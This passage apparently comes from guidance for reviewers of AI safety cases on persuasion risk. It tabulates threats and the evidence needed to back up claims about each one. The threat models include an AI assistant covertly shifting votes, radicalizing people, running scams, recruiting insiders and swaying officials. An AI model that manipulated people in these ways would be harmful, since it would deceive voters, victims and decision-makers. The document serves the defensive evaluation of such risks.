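9. Does the argument depend on someone reporting an approach, checking a payment or blocking an account? If so, ask for evidence that those safeguards work.

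A developer may have good answers to most of these questions for one threat and none for another, so the reviewer should accept or reject the claim separately for each threat. The last column of the table gives examples of wording that overstates the evidence.

| Threat | Claim an average can support | Extra evidence needed | Wording to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election: outside campaign | The model would shift too few votes to overturn a stated margin | Response rates, effects on voting intention, how long they last | "The model can't influence elections" |
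| Election: control of a popular assistant | Its covert effect on votes is below a stated limit | A trial with tens of thousands of people, and the assistant's share of voters | "The effect was not statistically significant" |
| Radicalization: lone attacker | None | Case reviews with a comparison group, chat logs, safeguards introduced for randomly chosen users first | "No participant became violent" |
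| Fraud: bulk scam | The scam would lose money, if the average is a success rate for paying or an easier step | Cost per attempt, loss per victim, results for the people scammers reach | "The model is no more persuasive than a human scammer" |
| Fraud: payment clerk | None about a particular clerk | Trials with payment staff, including impersonation, and the company's approval rules | "Most participants noticed the scam" |
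| Insider recruitment | None, unless it is a success rate for a comparable act | Successes in a decoy test, the number of people with access, and reporting rates if the argument relies on them | "The average employee would refuse" |
| Official capture | How far a typical person's judgement moves, which matters if a decision is close | Trials with similar officials, and evidence that independent people check the adviser's answers | "Officials are too experienced to be manipulated" |
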